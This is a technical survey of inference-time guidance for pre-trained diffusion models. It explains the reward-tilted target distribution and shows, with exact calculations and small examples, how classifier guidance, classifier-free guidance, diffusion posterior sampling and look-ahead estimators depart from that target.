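# Inference-time guidance of pre-trained generative models: why the heuristics fail and when they can be provably improved

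## Diffusion models, rewards and the tilted distribution

Inference-time guidance steers a generative model while it produces an output, without retraining it. A laboratory trains a model once on data such as images or protein structures. Users may later want particular kinds of output, such as pictures that match a caption, proteins that bind to a given target, or a sharp photograph consistent with a blurred one. Retraining the model for each request is expensive, so practitioners usually keep its weights fixed and change the procedure that draws samples from it.

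Inference-time guidance involves a base distribution p, which the model samples from when nobody steers it, and a reward function r, which scores each finished output. The user wants outputs that score highly but still look like samples from p. These goals conflict, and most of the theory starts by defining an exact compromise between them, called the tilted distribution. Much of that theory concerns diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator, so this section first explains how they work.

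### Adding noise and removing it

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling data. Take a clean data point X drawn from p, say an image written as a list of d numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise Z, which is d independent draws from a standard bell curve:

X_σ = √(1−σ²) X + σZ.

The noise level σ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). We write p_σ for the density of X_σ. As σ grows, p_σ becomes a more blurred version of p, and at σ = 1 it is the standard Gaussian, whatever p is.

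The network learns the score, s_σ(x) = ∇ log p_σ(x), at every noise level. At a point x, the score is a vector that points toward nearby regions where the noised density is higher. It has a second reading that matters for everything later. Suppose someone hands over a noisy point x and asks for the average of all the clean points that might have produced it. The function that returns this average is the denoiser, and a classical identity, Tweedie's formula, ties it to the score:

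E[X | X_σ = x] = (x + σ² s_σ(x)) / √(1−σ²).

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof. The density p_σ is an average of Gaussians, one for each clean point x₀, with mean √(1−σ²) x₀ and variance σ². Differentiating one of these Gaussians multiplies it by (√(1−σ²) x₀ − x)/σ². By Bayes' rule, dividing the averaged derivative by p_σ(x) weights each clean point by how likely it is to have produced x, and rearranging gives the formula. Apart from the rescaling, denoising is therefore one gradient ascent step on the log-density with step size σ², as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it.

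The denoiser returns an average of plausible outputs, which need not be plausible itself. Suppose p puts probability one half on −1 and one half on +1. The denoiser is then tanh(√(1−σ²) x/σ²). For large positive x it is close to +1, as it should be, but at x = 0 it is 0, which p never produces. Some common guidance methods evaluate the reward at this average.

The score can be learned without a formula for p_σ, because the average value of −Z/σ given X_σ = x is exactly s_σ(x). The trainer adds noise of known value Z to a data point and trains the network to predict −Z/σ from the result, penalising the squared error. The best predictor under squared error is the conditional average, which is the score.

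Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise and lowering σ in small steps. At each step, the sampler moves the current point slightly along the score, rescales it, and adds a little fresh noise. With exact scores and infinitely small steps, the point has distribution p_σ at every noise level, and so has distribution p at the end. A deterministic version, the probability flow, halves the score term and adds no noise. It passes through the same distributions, although the individual paths differ.

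### What accurate scores guarantee

A diffusion model with accurate scores can sample from almost any p, even though sampling from a high-dimensional distribution with many separate modes (regions where it concentrates its probability) is usually intractable. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) proved this under the mild conditions that the score is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning it does not change too abruptly from point to point, and that the data have finite variance and finite KL divergence from a Gaussian. If the learned score has root-mean-square error of about ε, then roughly L²d/ε² steps bring the sampler within ε of p in total variation, a distance defined below.

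The bound is the sum of three errors. The first comes from starting the sampler at a pure Gaussian instead of at fully noised data, and it shrinks exponentially with the length of the noising process. The second comes from taking steps of finite size, and the third from using slightly wrong scores. The third error depends only on the average score error over points that the noising process visits. Earlier analyses required the score to be accurate everywhere, which no network can achieve because there is hardly any training data in regions of very low probability. Others required conditions on p that rule out well-separated modes, or had bounds that grew exponentially with d.

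An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of operations it needs is at most a fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem, here the dimension d, the inverse accuracy 1/ε and the size of the data. An exponential count such as 2^d already exceeds 10³⁰ at d = 100, but a polynomial count can also be very large. When the data lie in a ball of radius R and nothing else is known, Chen and colleagues obtain a bound of about d³R⁸ max(R, √d)⁴/ε¹² steps, with error measured in a different distance. With R = √d, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 10³⁹ steps. Practical samplers do well with far fewer. Such a bound is still useful because it shows that the number of steps need not grow exponentially.

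Later work has greatly reduced the number of steps needed. *Sublinear iterations can suffice even for DDPMs* (2025) surveys earlier results showing that about d steps suffice for essentially any distribution. It also proves that samplers that add fresh noise can use fewer than d steps, which was already known for deterministic samplers. *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (Gatmiry, Chen and Salim, 2026) considers data from a bounded distribution of radius R blurred by Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. Its method needs about (R/τ)² steps times a power of log(1/ε), with no explicit dependence on d, but it requires a stronger assumption that large score errors are rare.

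All these results take the score as given, but learning it can be hard. Chen and colleagues point out that known hardness results for learning mixtures of Gaussians carry over to learning their scores. Theorists separate the difficulty of learning the score from that of sampling by assuming a score oracle, which gives the algorithm the exact score at any point and any noise level. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, use this oracle and assume only that p is supported in a ball of known radius C. Base sampling then takes time polynomial in d, 1/ε and C. Whether steered sampling also takes polynomial time depends on the reward, and for some very simple rewards it almost certainly does not.

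The idealisation leaves out score errors. These do little harm to base sampling because the sampler mostly stays where the network has seen data, but steering can push it outside those regions. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), a second paper by the same three researchers, describes the effect of score errors on steering as largely an open question.

### The tilted distribution

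The standard target for steering is

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z_λ, where Z_λ = E_p[exp(λ r(X))].

The constant Z_λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e^λ. At λ = 0 the target is the base distribution p, and as λ grows the target puts more probability on high-reward outputs. Outputs that are impossible under p are also impossible under the target.

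Why an exponential, and not some other increasing function of the reward? The usual answer is a derivation from an objective. Suppose one looks for the distribution q with the highest expected reward and asks for nothing more. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. So the objective needs a term for staying close to p. The common choice is the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(X)/p(X))], which is zero when q = p, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives weight to outputs that p excludes. The problem becomes: maximise

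E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p).

To solve it, measure the divergence of q from the tilted distribution instead. Substituting the definition of p_λ into the logarithm gives

KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ E_q[r] + log Z_λ,

and therefore

E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p) = (1/λ) log Z_λ − (1/λ) KL(q‖p_λ).

Only the last term on the right depends on q. It is never positive and is zero exactly when q = p_λ. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, and the objective at any other q is lower by KL(q‖p_λ)/λ.

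A base distribution with two equally weighted modes illustrates the compromise. Suppose every output in the first mode has reward 0, every output in the second has reward 2, and λ = 1. The tilt multiplies the first mode's weight by 1 and the second's by e², so the second mode has probability e²/(1+e²), about 0.88, after tilting. The distribution within each mode is unchanged because the reward is constant there. The table compares this result with the two obvious alternatives.

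| Distribution | Weight of better mode | Expected reward | KL divergence from base | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tilted | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| Better mode only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

For a general reward gap R, the better mode has weight 1/(1+e^(−λR)). *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) evaluates guidance methods against this formula. In the example, doubling λ raises the better mode's weight to 0.98.

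Because the tilt is exponential in the reward, a rare output with a large reward can dominate the tilted distribution. Suppose one output in a million under p earns a reward of 20 and all others earn 0. With λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the weight of that output by e²⁰, about 485 million, and it takes up more than 99 per cent of the tilted distribution. If the scoring model gave that reward by mistake, a perfect sampler will still return the output almost every time. The KL penalty limits departures from p, but a large enough reward can always outweigh it.

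KL divergence is only one way to measure closeness, and Moitra and colleagues stress that no choice is canonical. Penalising the distance that outputs move, for instance, gives a different target, in which each base output shifts toward higher reward and each mode keeps its share of the samples. The tilted distribution is the most studied target, partly because it includes conditioning on evidence, which doesn't require choosing a measure of closeness.

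### Three tasks in one formula

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, sort the applications by where the reward comes from.

In class conditioning, the user wants outputs with a given label y, such as images of dogs or proteins that are enzymes. A classifier gives P(y | x), the probability of the label given the output. If r(x) = log P(y | x) and λ = 1, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) P(y | x), so by Bayes' rule it equals the conditional distribution p(x | y). Text prompts work the same way, with the prompt as y.

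In an inverse problem, the task is to reconstruct a clean image x from a measurement y = Mx + noise, where M is a known matrix and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. This means filling in missing parts of a picture if M deletes some pixels, or sharpening a blurred picture if M averages neighbouring pixels. The reward is the log-likelihood of y given x, which is r(x) = −‖Mx − y‖²/(2s²) up to a constant. Again, λ = 1 gives the exact posterior, the distribution of clean images given y. Because this reward is quadratic in x, it is the natural test case for theory.

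Human preference is a different kind of reward. Models such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learn from human judgements to score images, and designers of drugs and proteins similarly use predicted binding strength or stability as rewards. The scale of these scores is arbitrary and no rule of probability singles out λ = 1, so someone has to pick λ, usually by looking at the results.

The case for sampling the tilted distribution exactly is stronger for the first two kinds of reward than for preference scores. In the first two, the target is the correct answer to a question about the data, to the extent that p and the likelihood are correct, so a sampler that misses it gives wrong probabilities. With preference scores, the target is a reasonable convention, with λ as the exchange rate between reward and divergence, and missing it is not in itself a factual error.

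### How close is close enough

No practical algorithm samples p_λ exactly, so a guarantee has to specify how the distance from p_λ is measured. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.01, the probability that a single output passes any given test differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. In the two-mode example, the total variation between the base and the tilted distribution is 0.38, which is the difference in the weight they give to the better mode.

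The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired draws, over all ways of pairing draws from one with draws from the other. This distance can be tiny even when total variation and KL divergence are as large as possible. Lu gives the example of one distribution that always returns 0 and another that always returns a tiny positive number ε. Their total variation is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, but their Wasserstein-2 distance is only ε.

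A similar problem can arise with real images. Researchers often suppose that these occupy a thin, curved surface inside the space of all pixel arrays. If so, a diffusion sampler almost never lands exactly on that surface, because it leaves a trace of noise on its output. The total variation distance between its output distribution and the true one is then 1, however good the pictures are. For this reason, Chen and colleagues switch to Wasserstein distance when they assume only that the data are bounded, and Moitra and colleagues also use it to state their results for tilted distributions.

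Wasserstein distance stays small when outputs have faint grain or when a few of them are grossly wrong. If two modes lie a distance D apart, a sampler can send one output in a hundred to the wrong mode and still be within D/10 of its target. The distance is large when the mode weights are badly wrong. In the two-mode example, a sampler that ignores the reward misplaces 38 per cent of its outputs and has a Wasserstein error of about 0.6 D. On bounded data, a small total variation implies a small Wasserstein distance, but the converse is false.

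### A correct sample and a good output

A person who wants one attractive picture has little reason to care about any of these distances. In the two-mode example, an exact sampler returns the worse mode 12 per cent of the time, so a crude procedure that always returns the better mode would suit them better. The crude procedure is dangerous, however, for somebody reconstructing a medical scan from a noisy measurement. If two anatomies fit the measurement with odds of 88 to 12, it would never return the less likely one, even though that anatomy could be the patient's.

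Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways that steering a language model can go wrong. The chosen target distribution may not express what people want, or the method may fail to sample from that target. They concede that for tasks such as translation, a user may care only about the single best output. They still see reasons to keep the whole distribution, because it conveys the model's uncertainty and because the most probable output is often poor.

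Average reward is the easiest thing to measure in experiments, but it cannot show whether a method samples the tilted distribution. In the table above, the collapsed distribution has an average reward of 2.00 and the correct one has 1.76, so ranking by reward alone would put the wrong sampler first.

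## How guidance approximates the exact correction

To sample the tilted distribution p_λ, a diffusion sampler needs the score of p_λ at every noise level. The pre-trained network supplies only the score of the base distribution p. An exact formula gives the difference between the two scores, but evaluating it for a large model takes too much compute, so the common guidance methods replace it with an approximation that takes less.

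### The exact guidance term

Suppose someone adds noise to samples from p_λ instead of samples from p. The noised density at a point x is again an average of Gaussians, one for each clean point x₀, but each Gaussian now carries an extra weight exp(λ r(x₀))/Z_λ. Using Bayes' rule, Lu separates this weight from the base density:

p_{λ,σ}(x) = p_σ(x) h_σ(x) / Z_λ, where h_σ(x) = E_p[exp(λ r(X)) | X_σ = x].

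Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constant Z_λ:

∇ log p_{λ,σ}(x) = s_σ(x) + ∇ log h_σ(x).

The last term is the exact guidance term. If the sampler adds it to the network's score at every step and otherwise runs as before, it draws from the tilted distribution. The function h_σ averages the exponentiated reward over the clean outputs that could have produced the noisy point x, weighting each by its probability given x.

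At σ = 1 the noisy point carries no information about the clean output, so h_σ is constant and the correction is zero. This is why tilted sampling can start from the same Gaussian noise as base sampling. As σ approaches 0, only one clean output remains consistent with x, and for a smooth reward the correction approaches λ∇r(x). At the noise levels between, Tweedie's formula gives a useful reading of the correction. Apply the formula to p_λ and to p, and subtract:

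∇ log h_σ(x) = (√(1−σ²)/σ²) × (E_{p_λ}[X | x] − E_p[X | x]).

So exact guidance shifts the denoiser's average from its correct value under the base distribution to its correct value under the tilted distribution.

This construction is called the Doob h-transform. In a sampler with discrete steps, the base model assigns a probability to each possible next point, and the transform multiplies that probability by the value of h at the point and renormalises. The transform therefore favours points according to the rewards of the samples they could lead to. Lu shows that, of all ways to change the generation process, this one maximises λ times the expected reward minus the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered paths.

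Computing h is difficult. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* that each clean output drawn to estimate the average requires running the reverse diffusion from the current noise level down to zero. For a 50-step sampler, drawing one clean output at every step after the first takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 network evaluations on top of the base sampler's 50.

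One draw is also far too few when high rewards are rare. In the earlier case, one output in a million has a reward of 20 and the rest have 0. At high noise and λ = 1, h is about 486, and that one output contributes 485 of it. A thousand draws would miss that output 99.9 per cent of the time and return an estimate of 1. Lu also writes h as the solution of a differential equation, but solving that equation is as hard as computing the average.

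### Classifier guidance

If the reward is log P(y | x) for a label y and λ = 1, the average h_σ(x) is E[P(y | X) | X_σ = x], which equals the probability of the label given the noisy image. A classifier can learn this probability directly from noisy images, so there is no need to sample clean ones.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built a sampler on this fact. They train a classifier on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images. At each sampling step, the diffusion model gives a Gaussian for the next point, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The sampler computes the gradient g of the classifier's log-probability for y with respect to the noisy image, then draws the next point from a Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and the same covariance, where s is a scale the user chooses. The shift in the mean comes from a first-order expansion.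 Over a short step the log-probability is almost linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean without changing its covariance.

With s = 1, a perfect classifier, exact scores and very short steps, this procedure is exact. In practice, s = 1 worked poorly when Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier gave the final images about a 50 per cent probability of belonging to the requested class, but the images did not look like that class. Since the formula is correct at s = 1, the error must come from the learned networks or the step size.

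Raising s to 10 brought the classifier's probability close to 100 per cent. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, fell from 33.0 to 12.0. But recall, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. The best results came from guiding a model that already took the class as an input, which lowered FID from 10.9 to 4.6 at s = 1.

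Dhariwal and Nichol justify larger scales by noting that s∇ log P(y | x) is the gradient of log P(y | x)^s, so the sampler should favour images in proportion to P(y | x)^s. This reasoning is correct for clean images but introduces an error for noisy ones. Classifier-free guidance has the same error.

### Classifier-free guidance

The classifier used for guidance has to handle noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one usually does not work. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) also worried that classifier guidance might improve the usual quality measures by fooling the classifiers those measures rely on. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image fool a classifier.

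Their method needs only the diffusion model. During training, they hide the label from the network at random with a fixed probability, so that one network learns both the conditional score s_σ(x | y) and the unconditional score s_σ(x). At each sampling step, the sampler evaluates the network with the label and without it, and uses the combination

(1 + w) s_σ(x | y) − w s_σ(x).

By Bayes' rule, s_σ(x | y) − s_σ(x) is the gradient of log P(y | X_σ = x). The combination therefore equals the unconditional score plus (1 + w) times the gradient of an implicit classifier. With learned networks this is only an analogy, as Ho and Salimans stress, because the difference between two unconstrained network outputs is not in general the gradient of any function.

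*Generative Models*, a 2026 overview, reports that classifier-free guidance gives much better images in practice than classifier guidance. The overview's explanation is that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the label, whereas a conditional generative model has to account for the whole image.

### Tilting and adding noise do not commute

The intended target of classifier-free guidance is the distribution proportional to p(x) P(y | x)^{1+w}, which is the tilted distribution with reward log P(y | x) and λ = 1 + w. To sample it, one has to tilt the clean distribution first and then add noise. Classifier-free guidance instead adds noise first and tilts the noised distribution. Up to constants, the two densities at noise level σ are

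- tilt, then noise: p_σ(x) · E[P(y | X)^{1+w} | X_σ = x]
- noise, then tilt: p_σ(x) · (E[P(y | X) | X_σ = x])^{1+w}

The first contains an average of powers, and the second a power of an average. They agree at w = 0, where guidance reduces to plain conditional sampling. For w > 0 the average of powers is larger, unless every clean output consistent with x has the same label probability. The ratio between them changes with x, so their gradients differ too. The discrepancy is easy to overlook because it vanishes as σ approaches 0. The formula for the guided score is therefore correct for clean images, even though it is wrong at every noise level the sampler passes through before reaching them.

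*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two classes that never overlap. The label probability of a clean output is then always 0 or 1, so raising it to a positive power doesn't change it. The tilted distribution and the exact guidance term are therefore the same for every w > 0. Classifier-free guidance still pushes harder as w grows, and the paper proves that its samples crowd toward the edge of the chosen class.

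The earlier base distribution, split evenly between −1 and +1, shows how large the error can be. If the class y contains only +1, then at σ² = 0.5 and the noisy point x = 0, the exact correction to the unconditional score is √2, or about 1.41, for every w. Classifier-free guidance uses (1 + w)√2, which is about 7.07 at w = 4. By the Tweedie reading above, the exact correction moves the denoiser's average from 0 to +1, the only possible output, while the guided correction moves it to +5.

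### Diffusion posterior sampling

Many rewards are defined only on clean outputs. A program that compares a reconstruction with a blurred photograph, or a network that scores how well a picture matches a prompt, may give meaningless values on noise. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), introduced in 2022 for inverse problems, evaluates the reward at the denoiser's output instead. At each step the sampler

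1. computes the average clean output E[X | X_σ = x] with the denoiser,
2. evaluates the reward at that single point,
3. differentiates the result with respect to the noisy input x, which requires a backward pass through the denoiser and the reward, and
4. adds λ times this gradient to the score.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil describe the approximation as replacing the whole distribution of clean outputs given x with a single point at its mean. In the notation used here, DPS replaces E[exp(λ r(X)) | x] with exp(λ r(E[X | x])), which discards all information about the spread of the possible outputs. Users therefore usually tune the gradient's strength by hand, and the strength they choose can give the measurement too much or too little influence at intermediate noise levels. Burns and Fridovich-Keil find that this can produce reconstructions that contradict the measurement or the base distribution,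 even when the measurement is linear and only one mode fits it.

It helps to split the approximation into two steps. The first replaces the average exponentiated reward with the plain average reward, E[r(X) | x]. The gradients agree when λ is small, and Lu gives this small-tilt form as an approximation in its own right. The second step replaces the average reward with the reward of the average. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, derives the error of this second step exactly. At each noise level, the gradient of the average reward is

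∇E[r(X) | x] = (√(1−σ²)/σ²) × Cov(X, r(X) | x),

where the covariance runs over clean outputs consistent with x. DPS gives the same expression with r replaced by its straight-line approximation at the denoiser's average. It therefore misses whatever part of the reward curves over the range of possible outputs. The error is zero for a linear reward and disappears at low noise for a smooth one, but it can be large at high noise, when x is still compatible with several modes. In Kim's test on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a DPS step at high noise raised a preference score less than half as much as one at low noise.

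Some methods replace the single point with a Gaussian that matches the mean and covariance of the possible outputs. The covariance can be computed from the second derivatives of log p_σ. However, the average over this Gaussian has a closed form only for special rewards, such as the likelihood of a linear measurement with Gaussian noise. A single Gaussian is also still a poor approximation when the possible outputs form several separate modes.

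### Why the gradient passes through the denoiser

Step 3 is the computationally demanding part of DPS. Evaluating ∇r directly at the noisy point and adding it to the score would take less compute, but *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can push samples off the structure of the data.

Guo and colleagues assume that the data lie in a flat subspace of much lower dimension than the surrounding space, like a sheet of paper in a room. They choose a linear reward r(x) = ⟨g, x⟩ whose direction g is perpendicular to the subspace. Every possible output has reward 0, so the tilted distribution equals the base distribution and the exact guidance term is zero. But the raw gradient still pushes samples in direction g at every step. For one noise schedule, they show that the final sample is displaced from the subspace by more than 0.08 b₀ times the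 length of g on average, where b₀ is a lower bound on the guidance strength late in sampling.

Differentiating through the denoiser avoids this. The denoiser's derivative is proportional to the covariance of the clean outputs consistent with x. Those outputs all lie in the subspace, so the covariance removes any component of the gradient that points out of it. Guo and colleagues prove that the corrected gradient stays in the subspace for any data distribution supported there. In a simulation with a learned score and 16-dimensional data in a 64-dimensional space, gradients taken through the denoiser left much smaller errors outside the subspace.

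The theorem concerns the direction of the correction and does not establish that the samples have the right probabilities. When Guo and colleagues applied their gradient repeatedly to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an artificial reward, the reward rose and the images became more abstract.

### A two-point example

The same two-point base distribution, with a different reward, shows how DPS can fail even when the reward is linear. Let r(x) = vx, λ = 1 and σ² = 0.5. The denoiser given earlier becomes tanh(√2 x), and the probabilities of +1 and −1 given x are proportional to exp(√2 x) and exp(−√2 x). Multiplying these weights by exp(v) and exp(−v) and averaging gives

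h_σ(x) = cosh(√2 x + v) / cosh(√2 x),

and the exact guidance term is √2 [tanh(√2 x + v) − tanh(√2 x)]. DPS differentiates v tanh(√2 x), the reward of the average, and obtains √2 v [1 − tanh²(√2 x)]. At x = 0 the two expressions reduce to √2 tanh(v) and √2 v.

| v | Noisy x | Exact guidance term | DPS term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
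| 3 | −1.5 | 2.37 | 0.24 |

The exact term at x = 0 can never exceed √2, because at that value the sampler already treats +1 as certain, but the DPS term grows without limit as v increases. At v = 3, the exact correction moves the denoiser's average from 0 to 0.995, while DPS moves it to 3, which no mixture of −1 and +1 can have as its average. Since the reward is linear, the second step of the approximation introduces no error here, and the whole gap comes from replacing the average exponentiated reward with the average reward. Matching the variance with a Gaussian doesn't help, because it also gives √2 v at x = 0.

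At x = −1.5, the DPS correction is too small. The noisy point now favours −1, and the denoiser's output barely changes with x, so the DPS gradient is close to zero. The exact term is ten times as large because it accounts for the much higher reward at +1, even though that output is unlikely given the current point. DPS therefore pushes too hard when both modes are still plausible and too weakly when the sampler is heading for the one with lower reward.

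### Look-ahead estimates

The remaining approach estimates h_σ by sampling. At the noisy point x, the sampler draws k clean outputs X₁, …, X_k from the distribution of X given x, averages exp(λ r(X_i)), takes the logarithm, and differentiates the result with respect to x. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this the plug-in estimator. It evaluates the reward at plausible outputs rather than at their average, as DPS does.

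The average of the k exponentials is an unbiased estimate of h, but its logarithm underestimates log h on average. If half of the clean outputs consistent with x have λr = 0 and the other half have λr = 4, the exact value of log h is 3.33, but the estimate averages 2.00 with one sample and 2.66 with two. At k = 1 the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ r(X₁), so the method follows the average reward, as in the first step of the DPS approximation. Practitioners keep k small because each draw takes a lot of computation, and Dandapanthula and Boffi trace much of the reward hacking seen in guided models to this choice.

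Earlier work cited in the paper proves that the estimate converges to exact guidance as k grows. However, differentiating through the samples works only if they vary smoothly with x. In the two-point example, each sample is −1 or +1, and a small change in x almost never alters it, so the estimated gradient is zero almost everywhere, for any v and any k.

### Approximations in methods from 2026

Much recent work reduces the computation needed for look-ahead samples. According to Dandapanthula and Boffi, GLASS Flows draws each clean output by solving a separate differential equation from fresh noise, while Meta Flow Maps and Diamond Maps train networks that can produce a clean output in one step. These methods make a larger k practical but keep the same estimator. Flow map reward guidance follows the single deterministic path from the current point to a clean output and differentiates the reward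 along it, so it too does not account for the spread of possible outputs.

DPS is also still in use. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from electrical measurements at its surface. Other methods learn the average reward in advance. StitchVM, for example, trains a network to predict the final reward from a noisy image, but the training images come from a dataset rather than from the generator. Kim shows that at high noise the network's gradient follows the rewards of the dataset's images, which may differ from those of the images the generator would produce.

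Kim's own method, VaLoP, takes one step toward a less noisy point, evaluates a learned reward predictor there, and backpropagates the gradient to the current point. On image generators, it worked best when the noise at the second point was 60 to 80 per cent of the current level. Evaluating the predictor at a less noisy point reduces the error at high noise, but VaLoP still estimates the gradient of the plain average reward. In the two-point example with v = 3, a perfect estimate of that gradient at x = 0 would be 4.24, the same as for DPS.

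Text-to-image systems often combine these approximations. Kim first applies classifier-free guidance so that the image follows the prompt, then treats the guided model as the base model and adds reward guidance. The derivation of the exact term assumes that the base scores at all noise levels come from adding noise to one fixed distribution. Classifier-free guidance generally breaks this assumption, so even a perfect estimate of h would not guarantee samples from the tilted distribution.

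## Exact calculations for classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance uses the wrong score at every noise level above zero, but its final samples can still be correct. In the earlier two-point example, the class contains only +1, so the final sample is +1 for every w, however far the guided correction overshoots on the way. When a class contains more than one point, finding the distribution of final samples requires solving the sampler's equation of motion. Several groups have done this for simple distributions, assuming exact scores and infinitely small steps so that any remaining error comes from the guidance formula itself.

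### Two classes that never overlap

Chidambaram and colleagues study two equally likely classes on a line. The chosen class occupies the interval from α₁ to α₂, and the other occupies its mirror image, from −α₂ to −α₁. Because the classes do not overlap, the tilted distribution is the same for every w > 0.

The unconditional score at a noisy point x is the average of the two class scores, weighted by the probability of each class given x. The extra term that guidance adds to the conditional score therefore simplifies:

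w [s_σ(x | y) − s_σ(x)] = w · P(other class | x) · [s_σ(x | y) − s_σ(x | other class)].

So the extra push away from the other class is proportional to w and to the probability that x came from that class.

With the deterministic sampler, a sample first moves quickly toward the chosen class. The probability of the other class falls exponentially as x increases, so the push stays strong until x is of order ln w, where that probability has dropped to a small power of 1/w. For large w, this is well beyond α₂. The ordinary conditional flow then pulls the sample back. The signal level a = √(1−σ²) rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. On the way back, x shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1 − a, so it reaches α₂ only when 1 − a is of order 1/ln w. Too little of the process then remains for the sample to travel far into the interval, so it stops near the edge.

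The resulting theorem shows that the final sample lies between α₂(1 − 32/√(ln w)) and α₂ with probability at least 1 − e^(−cw), for some constant c > 0. Tilting itself gives points in this interval no extra weight.

The theorem requires ln w / ln ln w ≥ 1024, so w must have more than 4,000 digits, whereas experiments usually use weights below 20. It establishes the direction of the effect in the limit of large w but gives no estimate for practical settings. In simulations with uniform classes in two dimensions, however, samples do gather on the side away from the other class as w rises. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports similar behaviour for classifier guidance, where larger scales bend the trajectories away from the classifier's decision boundary.

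### Two overlapping Gaussians

When the classes are Gaussians with means +1 and −1 and variance 1, the calculation is simpler and informative at ordinary weights. Guiding toward the class at +1, the deterministic sampler follows

dx/da = 1 + w − w tanh(ax),

starting from a standard Gaussian at a = 0. With w = 0, every point moves exactly one unit to the right, which gives the correct class distribution. Solving the equation numerically for w = 4 and comparing the result with the tilted distribution gives these percentiles:

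| Distribution | 16th percentile | Median | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional (w = 0) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Tilted, w = 4 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Guided, w = 4 | 2.07 | 2.56 | 3.18 |

Guidance moves the samples much farther outward than tilting is supposed to, and it narrows their spread much more. About five in six guided samples lie beyond 2.07, but most samples from the tilted distribution do not.

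The gap between the guided samples and the tilted distribution widens with w. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for large w, the guided sample exceeds √(w+1)/4 with probability exponentially close to one. The bulk of the tilted distribution moves out only about as fast as (ln w)/2, because the label probability is already close to 1 there and raising it to a higher power changes little. Unlike with bounded classes, the samples do not move back, since the right-hand side of the equation is always at least 1.

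### Score errors at large weights

The swing past the data also makes guidance sensitive to errors in the learned scores. The guarantee for base sampling depends on the average error over points that the noising process visits, and a guided trajectory can move away from those points.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any positive level of average score error, some score estimates within that level send almost every sample outside the support of the data once w is large enough. In their example, the classes are uniform on [1, 2] and [−2, −1]. Both score estimates are exact up to the point R = ln(w)/32 and equal −x beyond it, which is the score of pure noise. These errors add little to the average because noised data rarely fall beyond R. But a guided sample does reach that region, where the guided score becomes −(1+w)x + wx = −x. This exactly cancels the sampler's rescaling term,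 so the sample stops moving. The output is exactly R with probability at least 1 − e^(−w/8).

This worst-case result shows that a small average error cannot guarantee good guided samples at every w, but other errors of the same size might do no harm. The weights are again far larger than those used in practice. The example needs R to be at least 2, so w must exceed 10²⁷, and smaller errors need larger weights. According to the error bound in the proof, ln w must grow like √(ln(1/ε)) for average squared error ε, which is a stronger requirement than the theorem states. The mechanism does not depend on these constants, and Chidambaram and colleagues use it to recommend that, for well-separated classes, practitioners choose the largest w at which trajectories do not swing past the data and return.

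### The sampler changes the answer

Without guidance, the deterministic sampler and the one that adds fresh noise produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that guidance breaks this agreement. In their example, the label c is a standard Gaussian number and the output is c plus independent standard Gaussian noise. Conditioning on c = 0 gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, while the unconditional distribution has variance 2. All the guided distributions are also Gaussians centred at 0, so only their variances differ:

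- tilted distribution: 2/(w+2)
- guidance with fresh noise: (2 − 2^(−2w))/(2w+1)
- deterministic guidance: 2^(−w)

| w | Tilted | Guided, fresh noise | Guided, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both samplers lose too much diversity. For large w, the sampler that adds fresh noise keeps about half the correct variance, while the deterministic sampler's variance shrinks exponentially.

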